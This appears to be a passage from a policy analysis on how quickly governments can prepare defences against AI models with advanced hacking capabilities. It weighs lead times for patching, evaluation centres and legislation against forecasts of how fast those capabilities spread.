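|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter to businesses | 8 days | None | None | None |
| Emergency patch, in an agency that is ready | 3 days | None | None | None |
| Scan of published government code | 1 month | About 1 week | None | None |
| Full patching at the current median | 43 days | 3 weeks | None | None |
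| Access to a restricted model, as for ENISA | 5 months | 4 months | 1 month | None |
| Getting agencies ready for three-day patching | 6 months | 5 months | 2 months | None |
| EU evaluation centre | 9 to 21 months | 8 to 20 months | 5 to 17 months | 2 to 14 months |
| Product security law, already passed | About 20 months | 19 months | 16 months | 13 months |
| Replacing a large old system | 3 years (assumed) | 35 months | 32 months | 29 months |

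The three-week column is the strictest test. It may be too strict because the rival model had safeguards, but it is the right test for a government that doubts they will hold.

The time capabilities take to spread matters most for the preparations in the middle rows. A government that expects seven months can wait until release to negotiate access or speed up patching, but one that expects three weeks cannot. No time in the table is long enough for the last three rows. Even if open-weight models take 11 months to match Mythos Preview, the law and the new system would come too late if work began only at release, and the evaluation centre probably would too.

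Usable forecasts existed early enough for some of these measures. The Cybench forecast of February 2025 came 14 months before the Mythos announcement. A government that had started building an evaluation centre then would have had enough time, even by the longest estimate for the centre in the seven-month column. The forecast underestimated the pace of progress, but it was good enough to justify starting. Few ministers would have paid for a new institution because of an academic paper about hacking puzzles, though, and their reluctance would have been understandable at the time.

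The formula is also too strict, because it counts a measure as useless until it is complete. An evaluation centre with ten staff can already test some models, and a department that has replaced half of its old systems has fewer weak points. Meeting the date does not guarantee safety either, because a determined attacker may get the capability before it is widely available.

### Is the right advice the same whatever the forecast?

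Many security officials would say that defenders don't need a forecast to know what to do. In December 2026, after the two Astra models had solved AISI's hardest range, Peter Haigh of the NCSC recommended passkeys, tested backups, well-protected administrator accounts and incident response practice, and acknowledged that none of this advice was new. Anthropic had said the same of its own advice in May, and *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, likewise describes effective security controls as the best defence.

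There is a strong case for improving basic security without waiting for forecasts. A forecast is useful only if it could change a decision, and basic security is worth its cost even if AI never improves again. Attackers were already exploiting software flaws in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). The Cyber Resilience Act also shows that European governments did not need to foresee Mythos to decide that insecure products were a problem.

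The case is weaker for expensive measures. Suppose that replacing an old system costs £10 million and would prevent an attack that would do £100 million of damage (both invented figures). Ignoring other benefits, the replacement is worth buying if the chance of that attack is above 10%:

chance of attack × damage prevented > cost

If all estimates of the chance fall between 20% and 40%, the government should pay, and a better forecast would not change that. If they range from 5% to 30%, the decision depends on which estimate the government believes, and a good forecast could prevent an expensive mistake in either direction. A department with 20 old systems and money to replace three also has to decide which ones attackers will be able to break into soonest, and the advice to replace old systems, though good, does not help it choose.

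Organisations have also known the familiar advice for years without following it. They are told to patch faster, for example, but patching became slower in 2025. A credible forecast may help a security manager get a budget that general advice did not, though this will probably work only a few times if the predicted attacks do not happen.

Haigh's own advice depends partly on evidence about AI. He said "the urgency" was new, and urgency is a judgement about how soon attackers will be able to do something. Fixing flaws within hours instead of days means paying for night shifts or automation, and the justification for that expense is AISI's finding that models now attack faster and more reliably. So the officials are right that the list of measures hardly depends on the forecast, but the forecast does affect how quickly and in what order to carry them out, and how much to spend.

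Standard security guides do not cover some of the slowest measures, such as building an AI evaluation centre, negotiating access to unreleased models and deciding who may pause a release. Because these measures are for models that do not exist yet, a government has to form some view of what those models will be like.

Forecasts can also go out of date while a government is still acting on them. On 22 June 2026, the cyber agency heads of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, warned that cyber risk assumptions "can become outdated in months, not years". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that the agency heads expected frontier AI to pose a greater risk than previously thought.

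This warning supports early action, because the facts will change while a government waits for certainty. It also counts against designing a slow measure around one forecast. AISI's experience with its ranges suggests that if the EU's evaluation centre opens with tests only hard enough for Mythos Preview, they will be out of date on its first day. Skilled staff, legal access to models and the money to build new tests will stay useful for longer, and they also take the longest to arrange.
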